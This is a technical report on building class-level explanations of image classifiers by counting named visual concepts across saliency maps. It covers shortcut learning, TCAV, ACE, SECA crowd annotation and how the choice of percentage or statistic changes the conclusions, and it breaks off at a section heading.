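# Counting visual concepts across image explanations to describe how a classifier decides

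## What a class-level claim says and how it is built

Counting visual concepts across image explanations is a way to describe how an image classifier decides. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "zebra" or "police van". Engineers show the network many labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its answers are mostly right. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a feature extractor, which turns the pixels into a long list of numbers, followed by a classifier head, which turns that list into an answer. In practice, the head gives every class a score, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. The learned rule is stored in millions of weights, and people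 cannot work it out by reading them.

A local explanation explains why the classifier gave its answer for one image. The most familiar kind, the saliency map, scores each pixel by its influence on the answer, and software usually draws it as a heatmap over the photograph. One way to get the scores is to compute how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly (the gradient). Another is to cover parts of the picture and record how the output changes. A third, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the class score.

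A saliency map is a grid of numbers, whatever method produces it. It can highlight the lower left corner of an image, but a person or another system has to identify what is there as a "watermark". *CE-FAM* (2025) proposes a way to attach words to such regions so that users don't have to supply the meaning themselves. A concept here is a visual thing or property that people can name, such as a watermark, grass or long hair. A class-level claim draws on many local explanations to describe how a classifier decides over all images of a class, for example "this network relies on the watermark when it answers 'horse'". Wan and colleagues call explanations at this level semi-local, between the single image and the model as a whole.

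Much of the interest in such claims comes from shortcuts, which are concepts that predict the label in the training data but are not part of what the label means. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a network that recognises cows on grassland but fails on cows at the beach, because grass had predicted "cow" well enough. As a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing on pictures that broke it. It had learned location, and an ordinary test set could not have revealed this because shape and location give the same answers there.

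The best-known real case is a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an older type of classifier, built on Fisher vectors and trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It scored well on horses, but on some horse pictures the heatmap was hottest in the lower left corner, over a source tag that about a fifth of the horse pictures carry. Cutting the tag out weakened the "horse" decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". According to Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the PASCAL VOC competition's organizers and entrants had overlooked the tags for many years.

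### Reading maps one by one, and averaging them

Samek and Müller point out that in the extreme case a single saliency map is enough to find the fault in the horse example, provided the picture happens to carry the tag. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras, and found that removing the watermark changed the trained network's classification in 1.2% of all images. If the saliency maps marked the watermark in only those images, someone who read 50 maps would have a 45% chance of seeing at least one that marks it and about a 2% chance of seeing at least three, which is perhaps the fewest needed to suspect a pattern.

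Lapuschkin's team looked through heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes but missed that their second classifier, a deep network, recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edge of the picture. They found this only later, with SpRAy, a method that clusters similar heatmaps. They call reading heatmaps by hand "a laborious and costly process which does not scale well".

People also misjudge the saliency maps they do read. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to learn whether the object or the caption had mattered more. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps for four pictures at a time and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50%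 for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two saliency methods and three kinds of object, and specialists might do better. But it used ordinary saliency maps, and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) still lists such maps among the techniques often used for image classifiers, while warning that judging explanations by eye can mislead.

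Averaging the maps pixel by pixel over the whole class works when the important features stay in the same place. In the ship pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues show, the wheelhouse matters in one image, the sails in another and the bow in a third, and the average of all the heatmaps is a blob in the centre of the frame. Suppose a watermark appears in a random corner of 20% of the pictures in a class, with a saliency of 1.0. Each corner then averages 0.05, while a horse's flank in the middle of every picture, with a saliency of only 0.3, averages 0.3. The watermark almost disappears from the average, even though it is the most salient feature in a fifth of the pictures. Clustering the maps, as SpRAy does, helps only partly, because the clusters still depend on position. To add up evidence about a watermark that moves, an analyst has to match the pictures by the names of the things in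 them and ignore the coordinates.

### The procedure in four steps

Methods that count concepts differ a good deal in their parts, but the sequence is much the same.

The analyst first collects pictures of one class and produces a local explanation for each. For the class "horse", these can be the pictures that people labelled "horse" or the ones that the classifier called "horse", and the two sets differ by the classifier's errors. The explanation may be a saliency map or a test edit, in which a program paints over a watermark, for example, and reruns the classifier to see whether the answer changes. Researchers call an edited picture that gets a different answer a counterfactual.

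The next step is to divide each picture into segments, which are regions that each carry a concept label. The labels can come from crowd workers, as in the SECA method, from an object detector, or from a segmentation model, which is a network that outlines things and names them. The label vocabulary affects the results. When Hinns and Martens wanted to edit the water around rowing boats, their segmentation model had no general label for water that worked on these pictures. It labelled the water "river" in some places and "sea" in others, so one concept took up two rows in the results.

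The third step puts explanations and labels together in a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. With test edits the entry is a yes or a no. With saliency maps the entry is a number, and Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use the mean saliency inside the segment:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y)$$

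Here $A(x,y)$ is the saliency of the pixel at position $(x,y)$, $M_i(x,y)$ is 1 inside segment $i$ and 0 outside it, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the segment. Dividing by $Z_i$ keeps a large meadow from scoring higher than a small watermark just because of its size. To turn this score into a yes or no ("the watermark is important in this map"), the analyst also needs a threshold, or a rule such as "among the three highest-scoring segments in the picture". A looser rule will produce a higher count.

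Last, the analyst summarises each column over the class and must decide how to treat pictures that do not contain the concept. An invented example with four horse pictures shows the difference this choice makes. A dash means the picture does not contain the concept.

| | watermark | mane | grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Picture 2 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Picture 3 | – | 0.6 | – |
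| Picture 4 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean over pictures with the concept | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean over all pictures, dash = 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Hinns and Martens define both means, calling them relative and absolute aggregation. The watermark is the most important concept in the class by the relative mean but ranks far behind the mane by the absolute mean. Both figures are correct because the relative mean measures how strongly the map marks a watermark when there is one, while the absolute mean also depends on how common watermarks are. Hinns and Martens warn that absolute aggregation gives more weight to whatever the segmentation model detects often and can hide rare cases, which an analyst looking for shortcuts most wants to find.

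### Five numbers behind one sentence

The denominator problem is worse when the summary is a percentage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have a watermark. The saliency map marks the watermark as important in 60 of those 100, and editing the watermark changes the predicted class in 25. Edits to all the other concepts in the set change the class 100 times. The sentence "the classifier relies on the watermark" can then come with any of the following figures.

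| Name | Calculation | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence rate | 100 / 1,000 | 10% | share of images that contain the watermark |
| Salience rate | 60 / 100 | 60% | among images with the watermark, share in which the explanation marks it as important |
| Flip rate | 25 / 100 | 25% | among images with the watermark, share in which editing it changes the predicted class |
| Overall flip rate | 25 / 1,000 | 2.5% | share of all images in which editing the watermark changes the predicted class |
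| Share of flips | 25 / (25 + 100) | 20% | of all class changes from any edit, share that came from the watermark |

The lowest and the highest differ by a factor of 24, and the classifier and the pictures are the same throughout.

The presence rate describes only the photographs, so it would be 10% even for a classifier that ignored watermarks. The "one fifth" in the PASCAL VOC example is also a presence rate, and the evidence that the classifier there relies on the tag comes from cutting and pasting it. Multiplying the presence rate by the flip rate gives the overall flip rate (10% × 25% = 2.5%). If a new set had watermarks in half the pictures, and the classifier treated them as before, the flip rate would stay at 25% and the overall flip rate would rise to 12.5%.

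The share of flips is the easiest to misread. Here, "20%" means 20% of successful edits, not of images, and one fragile image can add several flips to the total. The share also depends on which other concepts the analyst edits. If a finer segmentation model split the background into more pieces and editing them produced another 100 flips, the watermark's share would drop from 20% to 11% with no change in the classifier.

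In this report, reliance means that the classifier's answer depends on the concept, so that changing the concept alone would change the answer or its score. The flip rate is the closer measure of this. It is also the stricter of the two and can miss reliance, since a horse picture can lose half its "horse" score along with the watermark and still be classified as a horse. It can also overstate reliance if the edit damages something else in the picture. The salience rate is less direct because it involves no change to the picture. The 60% is evidence of reliance only to the extent that the saliency map is faithful, meaning that it matches what the classifier uses. The two rates also don't determine how many images they have in common. The 25 images that flipped could all be among the 60 that the map marked, or all among the other 40.

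The horse and zebra experiment of Hinns and Martens shows how this affects a published result. They tabulated the same edits twice. The watermark ranks last of the seven concepts they list by overall flip rate, with 1.2% against 5.3% for trees, but first by flip rate, with 24.5% against 23.8% for "banner" and 16.3% for trees. Dividing 1.2 by 24.5 gives a presence rate of 4.9%, very close to the 5% of all images in which they had planted a watermark, so the two tables are consistent and differ only in their denominators. For another set of images, of people doing sports and other activities, they report that rock accounts for 46.2% in the class "climbing", which is a share of flips. All three columns are headed "Frequency". The accompanying text explains which measure each column uses, but a reader who had only the percentages could not compare them.

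### TCAV, Visual-TCAV and ACE

Percentages of this kind predate the current tallies. The best-known early method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from Kim and colleagues, also computes a score that is a fraction of a class's images, but it does so without dividing the images into regions.

The user picks a concept, say "striped", and gathers pictures of it (30 were enough in some of the experiments) along with a set of random pictures. All of them go through the network as far as some layer $l$, and the activations there, the numbers that the layer outputs, become points in a space of many dimensions. A simple linear classifier then separates the striped points from the random ones. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$. For a picture $x$ and a class $k$ such as "zebra", the method computes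 how fast the class score would change if the activations moved a tiny step in that direction. This is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

where $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of picture $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the score of class $k$ as a function of those activations. A positive value means that a little more stripedness would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the value is positive:

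$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

with $X_k$ the set of pictures that have the label $k$. Any set of pictures will yield some vector, a meaningless set included, so Kim's team repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The test did some work: it threw out a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

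A TCAV score of 0.8 means that the slope was positive, however slight, for 80% of all pictures with the label, whether or not the concept is visible in them. It is therefore different from all five numbers above. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) object in particular to ignoring the size of the slopes, because "grass" and "dimples" could get identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributed far more to the answer. They trained small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a letter in a coloured square added to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the pictures, and then measured how much accuracy fell when the test pictures carried the wrong letter. For the networks trained with letters, TCAV gave high scores to both objects and letters, although the drops in accuracy showed that their relative importance differed greatly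 from network to network.

Their method computes, for each picture, how much of the class score comes from activations that match the concept in the places where the network detects it. Averaging this amount over many pictures, 200 per class in their experiments, gives a class-level figure that reflects size as well as sign. For a concept that every member of the class has, like stripes on zebras, they average over any pictures of the class. For a concept that only some members have, they use only pictures that contain it, such as church interiors for pews and exteriors for steeples. They do this to make the result independent of how often the concept appears, the same choice that underlies the relative mean in the table of four horses. In the letter experiment, the figures followed the measured accuracy better than TCAV's did. The network trained with letters on every picture had learned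 to predict "zebra" whenever the letters for taxi and cucumber were both missing. This is a problem for counting concepts, because a table of what the pictures contain does not show when the network relies on something absent.

TCAV requires a user to propose the concept to test. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, an algorithm designed to find concepts without that input. ACE takes 50 pictures of a class and cuts each into patches at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 pieces). It feeds the patches through a network, groups those with similar activations into 25 clusters, and discards the patches furthest from each cluster's centre. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept and gets a TCAV score. For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in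 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. Deleting the five most important concepts from pictures the network had classified correctly made it misclassify more than 80% of them.

ACE's design makes it poorly suited, though, to finding the rare patterns that make map-reading fail. It keeps a cluster if the patches come from more than half of the 50 pictures, if they come from more than a quarter of the pictures and number over 50, or if they number over 100. A watermark on one picture in ten would appear in about five pictures and would be unlikely to supply a hundred patches, so ACE would most likely discard it. ACE can also split what people regard as one thing. For example, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similarly high scores.

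Its clusters also have no names. Each is a group of patches that a person has to look at and name. When the researchers asked 30 people to do this, on average 56% gave the most frequent word for a cluster or a synonym of it. In one case, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". That is decent agreement for free description, but it is a problem for counting, because "face" and "person" would go into different columns.

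Naming concepts was still a problem seven years later. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, write that methods which analyse a finished classifier tend to recover factors that are faithful to its behaviour but unnamed. Their method uses a language model to propose a list of concepts for the class and CLIP (a model that matches pictures with text) to locate each concept in the images. It then fits these named maps to the classifier's own activations. *ConEx* (2026) also aims to discover, locate and score named concepts without anyone choosing them by hand, and it keeps TCAV's idea of a vector for each concept. Starting from a list keeps the names consistent across images. Unlike ACE, however, a method that starts this way will miss any concept that is not on the list, such as "watermark", however many images it analyses.

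## Tallies from crowd workers who describe salient regions

An analyst can show people the saliency maps and let them write down what they see, which removes the need for a fixed list of concepts. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that does this, called SECA (semantic concept extraction and analysis). Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, describe the highlighted regions in their own words, and a program turns the descriptions into a table for statistical analysis. Soilis's master's thesis, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (2020), describes an earlier version and gives more detail on many of the same experiments.

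In 2021 the team used crowd workers because the segmentation model they tried, DeepLabv3, could miss small details. It outlined an ambulance as a single piece and labelled it "bus", although the classifier was probably using smaller features such as the stripes and the flashing light. Newer methods have gone back to using segmentation models.

### From heatmaps to a table

SECA needs a random sample of pictures, the label that the classifier gave each one, and a saliency map for each. The maps come from SmoothGrad, a refinement of the gradient method. Plain gradient maps are full of isolated bright pixels. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture several times, computes a gradient map each time and averages the results:

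$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c(x)$ is the gradient map of picture $x$ for class $c$, and each $\varepsilon_j$ is a separate random sample of noise. The team averaged ten maps per picture at a noise level of 5%. Soilis had first compared three kinds of map on networks trained with one class's pictures altered by adding a square, adding a line or converting them to greyscale, and judged that gradient maps showed these planted features most reliably.

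The workers see each picture next to a copy with the heatmap overlaid. They draw a box around each highlighted thing, name it in one word and list its properties, such as colour or length. If the map highlights a blue cross on an ambulance, the entry is "cross" with the property "blue". Soilis hid the classifier's answer from the workers because it might influence what they write. He also decided against giving them a list of ready-made words because he thought it would bias the answers and lose information.

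With free text, somebody has to merge the words that mean the same thing. In the thesis, the analyst did this by hand, for example by mapping "cap" to "hat". SECA automates it with a program that corrects the spelling and replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups, 125 in the crowd experiment, and each group takes the name of the word nearest its centre. The algorithm joined "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach". But it put a lobster's "antenna" with words for network equipment, because a word's embedding is the same whatever picture the word describes. It also merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which is a problem if the analyst wants to know whether the classifier relies on the fingers that hold a fish.

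The result is a table with a row for each picture and a yes/no column for each thing ("hair"), each property ("short") and each pairing of the two ("short hair"). A 1 means that somebody described the concept in a highlighted region. A 0 can mean that the concept is not in the picture, or that it is there but the map did not highlight it. The share of ones in a column is therefore the share of pictures that contain the concept, multiplied by the share of those pictures in which the map highlights it. The table gives no way to separate these two shares, because nobody labels the rest of the picture. For example, 20% ones in a "watermark" column could mean that every picture has a watermark and the map highlights it in a fifth of them, or that a fifth of the pictures have a watermark and the map always highlights it.

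### Cramér's V and the coat

For each column, SECA tests whether the concept and the predicted label are independent. The chi-square test cross-tabulates the two and compares the observed count $O_i$ in each cell with the count $E_i$ that one would expect if the concept were equally common for every label:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

SECA keeps the column if independent data would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time. The value of $\chi^2$ also grows with the number of pictures, even when the percentages stay the same, so it is a poor measure of how strong an association is. Cramér's V corrects for this:

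$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures, $r$ the number of labels and $c$ the number of values the column can take. Since $c$ is always two, the minimum is 1. V is 0 when the concept is equally common for every label, and 1 when the label alone determines whether the concept is present.

One of the concepts that SECA returned in a test with planted text was "coat", with a share of 13% for female images and 2% for male images. The test used 100 images of each.

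| | Female | Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| No coat | 87 | 98 | 185 |

If coats had nothing to do with the label, one would expect 7.5 in each group. Every cell is off by 5.5, so

$$\chi^2 = 2\cdot\frac{5.5^2}{7.5} + 2\cdot\frac{5.5^2}{92.5} \approx 8.7, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{8.7}{200}} \approx 0.21$$

Balayn and colleagues report 0.19, and the rounding of the two percentages is enough to explain the gap.

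The coat is statistically significant, but the classifier had learned to tell the images apart by dates, times and city names that the researchers had written into them. Balayn and colleagues suggest that concepts like this may influence the classifier in a few images, or may be noise, since the coat always appeared right next to the text and a saliency map can highlight the area around the thing that matters. The few possibly irrelevant concepts in these tests all scored below 0.2, and the team ignored anything under that value afterwards. Soilis had already chosen the same cut-off based on concepts such as "red hair" (4% of female images, no male ones, V = 0.12), which he attributed to chance in the sample.

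The cut-off has a cost for anyone who is looking for shortcuts. With two classes of equal size, V simplifies to

$$V = \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{2\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of ones in the two classes and $\bar p$ is their average. A concept that never occurs in the second class needs a share of almost 8% in the first to reach 0.2. In the horse and zebra set of Hinns and Martens, 10% of the horse pictures carried a watermark. If the maps marked every one of them, V would be 0.23. If they marked only half, V would be 0.16, and the analyst would discard a real shortcut as noise.

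Common concepts can also score low, because V measures the association between a concept in the salient regions and the predicted label. A concept that the classifier uses equally for both classes gets a V near zero. In a task with ambulances and moving vans, annotators described something black in the highlighted regions of 83% of the ambulance images and 75% of the van images, and V was only 0.09. For tyres, the shares were 64% and 61%, and V was 0.02. The coat appears in only 7.5% of all images but scores twice as high as black, which appears in nearly 80%.

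Whether that is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. The vehicle network could choose among 1,000 classes, and black bumpers and tyres may well help it tell a vehicle from a fish, even if they do not help it tell an ambulance from a van. Soilis acknowledges this and suggests listing concepts by their frequency within each class when the analyst is interested in such features. Balayn and colleagues run such a frequency analysis alongside the tests.

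### Combinations, rules and trees

Classifiers may respond to combinations of concepts, so SECA also adds columns for the absence of each significant concept (NOT) and for pairs of concepts (AND), then repeats the tests. A NOT column on its own adds no evidence, because swapping the ones and zeros leaves V unchanged and "hour" always ties with "NOT hour". Pairs are more useful, because they can distinguish labels that a single column for "side" would not. When the maps highlighted the side of a vehicle along with a coloured stripe, the label tended to be "ambulance"; when they highlighted the side along with the underside, it tended to be "moving van". The extra columns can make the table very wide, and some will then pass the chi-square test by chance. For one set of pedestrian images, Soilis counted 1,265 columns without the NOT operator and 3,932 with it.

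SECA has two other tools for finding combinations. Association rule mining looks for statements such as "if long hair and black hair, then female", and builds longer rules only from parts that are themselves frequent. It ranks the rules by lift:

$$\mathrm{lift}(A \to y) = \frac{P(A, y)}{P(A)\,P(y)}$$

where $A$ is the combination of concepts and $y$ the label. A lift of 1 means no association. The trouble is that any combination found with only one label has a lift of exactly $1/P(y)$, however rare it is. In a task with three kinds of aquatic animal, the top 20 rules all had the same lift, 3.19. One concerned the body of a fish, highlighted in 25% of the sample, and another the head of the fish together with fingers, in 10%. A single slip can also reorder the list. "White year" was a planted shortcut that the annotators recorded in 74 female images and, by mistake, in one male image. Its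 lift fell from 2 to 1.97, and it dropped to eleventh place. Requiring a minimum frequency cleans up the ranking, but it removes rare shortcuts as well.

A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions that predicts the classifier's label from the table. For the pedestrians, the first question was whether the annotators had written "long". When "long", "ear", "background", "black" and "road" were all absent, the tree predicted "male", which was right for 96% of the 25 images that reached that branch. When "road" was present and the other four were absent, it predicted "female", based on four images. Soilis had only 300 rows for 78 columns, too few to make the lower branches very reliable, and concluded that trees are poorly suited to this kind of table. Balayn and colleagues keep them as an option but advise using only the top levels when data are scarce.

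### Planted dates, colours and cities

Nobody fully knows what a trained network uses to classify images, so Balayn and colleagues tested SECA on shortcuts they had planted themselves. They added text to street surveillance photographs of pedestrians from the PA-100K dataset, following four schemes, and then trained networks to classify each person as male or female.

| Scheme | Text on female images | Text on male images | Top concept and its V |
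|---|---|---|---|
| Time | date | date and time | hour, 0.93 |
| Colour | white date | yellow date | yellow year, 0.96 |
| City | date; or date, time and city | date and time; or date and city | NOT city AND NOT minute, 0.50 |
| Colour and time | white date; or yellow date and time | yellow date; or white date and time | yellow hour, 0.60 |

All four networks classified at least 98.98% of the test images correctly, so they had clearly learned to use the text, and SECA ranked the planted concepts highest each time. The city scheme was the hardest. Half the images in each class show a time and half show a city, so neither concept alone predicts the label. The pair "NOT city AND NOT minute" is predictive because it matches the female images that show only a date.

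Each combination in the last two rows covers only half of one class, so even perfect maps and perfect annotators would give it a V of about 0.58. The lower values in these rows therefore do not mean that the networks relied less on the text. A concept can have a V of 0.5 and still determine the answer in every image where it occurs.

The time scheme exposed a limit of the maps. The female images showed only a date, but SmoothGrad often failed to highlight it. Instead it highlighted roughly the area where a male image would show the time, and Soilis concluded that the network had learned to detect whether a time was present. Annotators cannot name an empty patch of background. The table includes the absence only because annotators write "hour" for the male images and the program adds a column for its opposite. If the missing thing appeared in neither class, no annotator would name it, and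 the table would have no column for it.

The planted text is also a lenient test, because the people who labelled the images had planted it themselves and knew what to look for. Balayn and colleagues did the labelling instead of crowd workers, both here and in the experiments on orientation, fish and vehicles below. They labelled 300 images per task according to the paper, though the thesis gives 200 for the planted text. According to Soilis, one person labelled each task, after the two annotators had agreed on which concepts to record and what to call them. He concedes that this brings their own biases into the study. The results are good evidence that the statistics can recover a shortcut once the maps highlight it and somebody has named it, but the experiments did not test whether someone unaware of the planted text would have named it.

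### Orientation, fish and vehicles

In another test, the team left the images unaltered but selected them so that the network trained on men photographed from the front and women photographed from behind. "Hair" then had a V of 0.71 for the female class and "neck" 0.61 for the male class, with "cheek", "jaw" and "nose" lower on the male list. For the network trained without this selection, "long hair" and "short hair" ranked highest, but "hair" alone was not significant, presumably because the maps highlighted hair on both men and women. An analyst who recorded hair in a single column, regardless of length, would have missed the most important concept.

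The ambiguous zeros weaken the orientation result. The selection put faces in only one class and the backs of heads in only the other, so a map that highlighted the head in every image would produce much the same table. The high V for "hair" is consistent with a network that relies on hair, but the difference between the two sets of photographs could explain much of it.

The loosely named fish task, which covers lobsters, great white sharks and a freshwater fish called the tench, avoids this problem because it compares two networks on the same classes. One was a standard network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The other was the same network after further training on these three classes alone. In ImageNet, the sharks are in the sea, the lobsters mostly on plates and the tench in the hands of anglers, so Balayn and colleagues expected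 the extra training to make the network rely more on the backgrounds. SECA listed water, grass, trees and plates for the retrained network, and they write that these concepts were not relevant for the original one. However, "water" already had a V of 0.6 for the original network and rose to 0.7, and "white plate" was also on the original list, at 0.31. The retrained network may therefore rely more on the background, but the difference is one of degree.

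For ambulances and moving vans, the original network's list began with "stripe" (V = 0.5). After the network was trained further on the two classes, its list began with "light" (0.61) and included "road" (0.32). Nobody knows the right answer, since the team assumed what the extra training would do and did not measure it by editing the images. The team also ran a second network design, VGG16, on the fish task, and seven of its top ten concepts matched those of the first network. The mismatches, such as shark fins for one and shark heads for the other, could plausibly reflect differences between the two networks.

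Balayn and colleagues compare SECA's lists with those of ACE, which clusters image patches by their activations. ACE mostly returned colours. For the pedestrians, it gave "gray sidewalk" and "white shirt or back", while SECA gave hair length, ears and necks. Grey appeared in the highlighted regions of 59% of female and 68% of male images, so it hardly separates the two groups. The team count this against ACE, but ACE is designed to find concepts that raise a class's score, and one concept can raise the scores of two classes. The team also had to name ACE's clusters themselves, and kept only concepts they recognised in at least five of the ten example patches. The comparison shows that SECA's output is easier to read and gives more detail about what separates the classes. As Soilis acknowledges, it cannot show which list is closer to what the network uses.

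The yes/no entries also don't record how strongly the map highlighted a concept. Soilis tried the average heat inside each box instead. For the pedestrians, the top ten concepts and their order stayed the same. For the vehicles, seven of the ten stayed the same but the order changed. "Window AND side" appeared in 61% of ambulance images and 31% of van images, which gave it a V of 0.29. But the heat was stronger when it did appear on a van, so the average heat was similar for the two classes and the association was no longer significant.

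### How many pictures, and how fine the labels

To find out how many images are enough, the researchers labelled 800 for each task. They used the results from a random 400 as the reference, drew samples of 20 to 400 from the rest, and repeated this ten times. Concepts with a V above 0.4 reappeared reliably with 100 images, and those above 0.2 with about 300. In the fish task, the average error in V fell from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300.

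The weaker concepts did much worse. Even with 400 images in each half, the second half recovered only about 60% of the first half's significant concepts for the pedestrians, and about 80% for the fish and vehicles. The share of concepts found that were also in the reference was 0.9 for the fish task at 300 images according to the paper, but around 0.8 according to the thesis, which also gives 0.7 for the pedestrians. Most of the disagreement concerned concepts with a V below 0.2. Since the reference comes from the same method, the experiment measures only whether SECA's results are consistent, and an error in the maps for every image would count as a success.

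The ranking of concepts depended on how fine the labels were. At the coarsest level, the annotators called every part of a lobster "lobster" and everything behind it "background". At the middle level they separated claws from bodies and water from food, and at the finest they recorded faces, shirts and tomatoes. The parts of the shark had values of about 0.65 or lower when each had its own column, but 0.83 when merged into one "shark" column. The background concepts were at 0.74, so they ranked above the shark's parts in the detailed table and below the merged shark in the coarse one. From the same images and maps, an analyst could conclude that the network recognises the sea if they used the detailed table, or the shark if they used the coarse one. Merging colours into broader categories did not change the conclusions. Balayn and colleagues recommend fine labels for repairing a data set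 and suggest grouping them with OR to get an overview.

### Crowd workers in place of the researchers

For the retrained fish network, the team recruited experienced crowd workers from the UK and the USA on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each batch of ten images to three people. A batch took 28 minutes on average. Most workers who finished in under 15 minutes described only one or two simple regions per image, while slower workers averaged 2.8.

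The workers' tables contained the main background concepts: water with the sharks; grass, trees and human body parts with the tench; and plates with the lobsters. They matched the researchers' own labels much less closely in the details.

| Fineness of the researchers' labels | Share of crowd concepts that the researchers also found | Share of researchers' concepts that the crowd also found | Average error in V |
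|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarsest | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Balayn and colleagues attribute most of this to differences in vocabulary. They had written "shellfish" and "sauce" where the workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid", and the program that matched the two lists often failed to pair them. Some of the workers' words were better because they distinguished the caudal fin from the dorsal fin, while the researchers had written only "fin". The large error in the last row arose because the researchers made their own labels coarser but left the workers' words unchanged. They conclude that crowd workers give similarly correct results, missing only a few fine-grained concepts.

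The workers' table is a reasonable first search for shortcuts, because the workers found the big things in the background, but its rankings and borderline concepts are unreliable. An analyst who has only this table still faces concepts that are split because workers used different words for them, and each fragment gets a lower V than the whole concept would. For example, some workers wrote "man head" or "boy head" and others "human head", and the clustering put these in two separate groups, one of which then looked irrelevant. The average error of 0.18 is also nearly as large as the cut-off of 0.2 and about seven times the error from working with 300 images.

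### How far people agree

SECA's experiments compare a crowd with the researchers, whereas Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) compared annotators with one another in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They attached a small extra network to one that recognises bird species, to reproduce each species' score from only five internal features. For each picture, they kept the fewest features that together supplied 90% of the evidence in favour of the species, usually two or three, and drew a heatmap for each feature. Five people then sorted the heatmaps for 12 species into groups and named the groups. They could leave out any heatmap that made no sense to them.

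The annotators left many maps unnamed, roughly 20% to 40% in most species. They largely agreed on which ones, and the most common outcomes were that all five people named a map or that none did. On average, a pair of annotators had both named 79% of the maps that at least one of them had named. Some of the rejected maps highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear patch of background, and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues point out that these may be warning signs about the classifier. The instructions also told the annotators not to create a concept for just one or two images. A tally made this way is likely to miss the odd, rare patterns that an audit for shortcuts is meant to find.

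Annotators grouped the maps fairly consistently. When each group from one annotator could match at most one group from the other, 78% of the commonly named maps fell in corresponding groups. The figure rose to 91% when a group could match several, such as one person's "wing" matching another's "open wing" and "body" together. Annotators agreed much less on names. Only 57% of the maps in the one-to-one matches had names with the same meaning, counting "beak" and "nose" as the same. Including pairs where one name contained the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", raised this to 98%. People mostly saw the same regions but described them at different levels of detail, and this difference reversed the order of shark and sea.

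Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also used the names to calculate percentages for each class. In one annotator's labels, the explanation for 88% of the pictures of the black-capped vireo, a small songbird, was "eye" alone, and the researchers took this to mean that the network used only the eye. For this species, pairs of annotators agreed on 86% of the grouping but only 35% of the exact names. A second annotator could have grouped the maps in nearly the same way, named the largest group "head", and reported that the network recognises the bird by its head.

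## Labelling a few images and extending the label to a whole class

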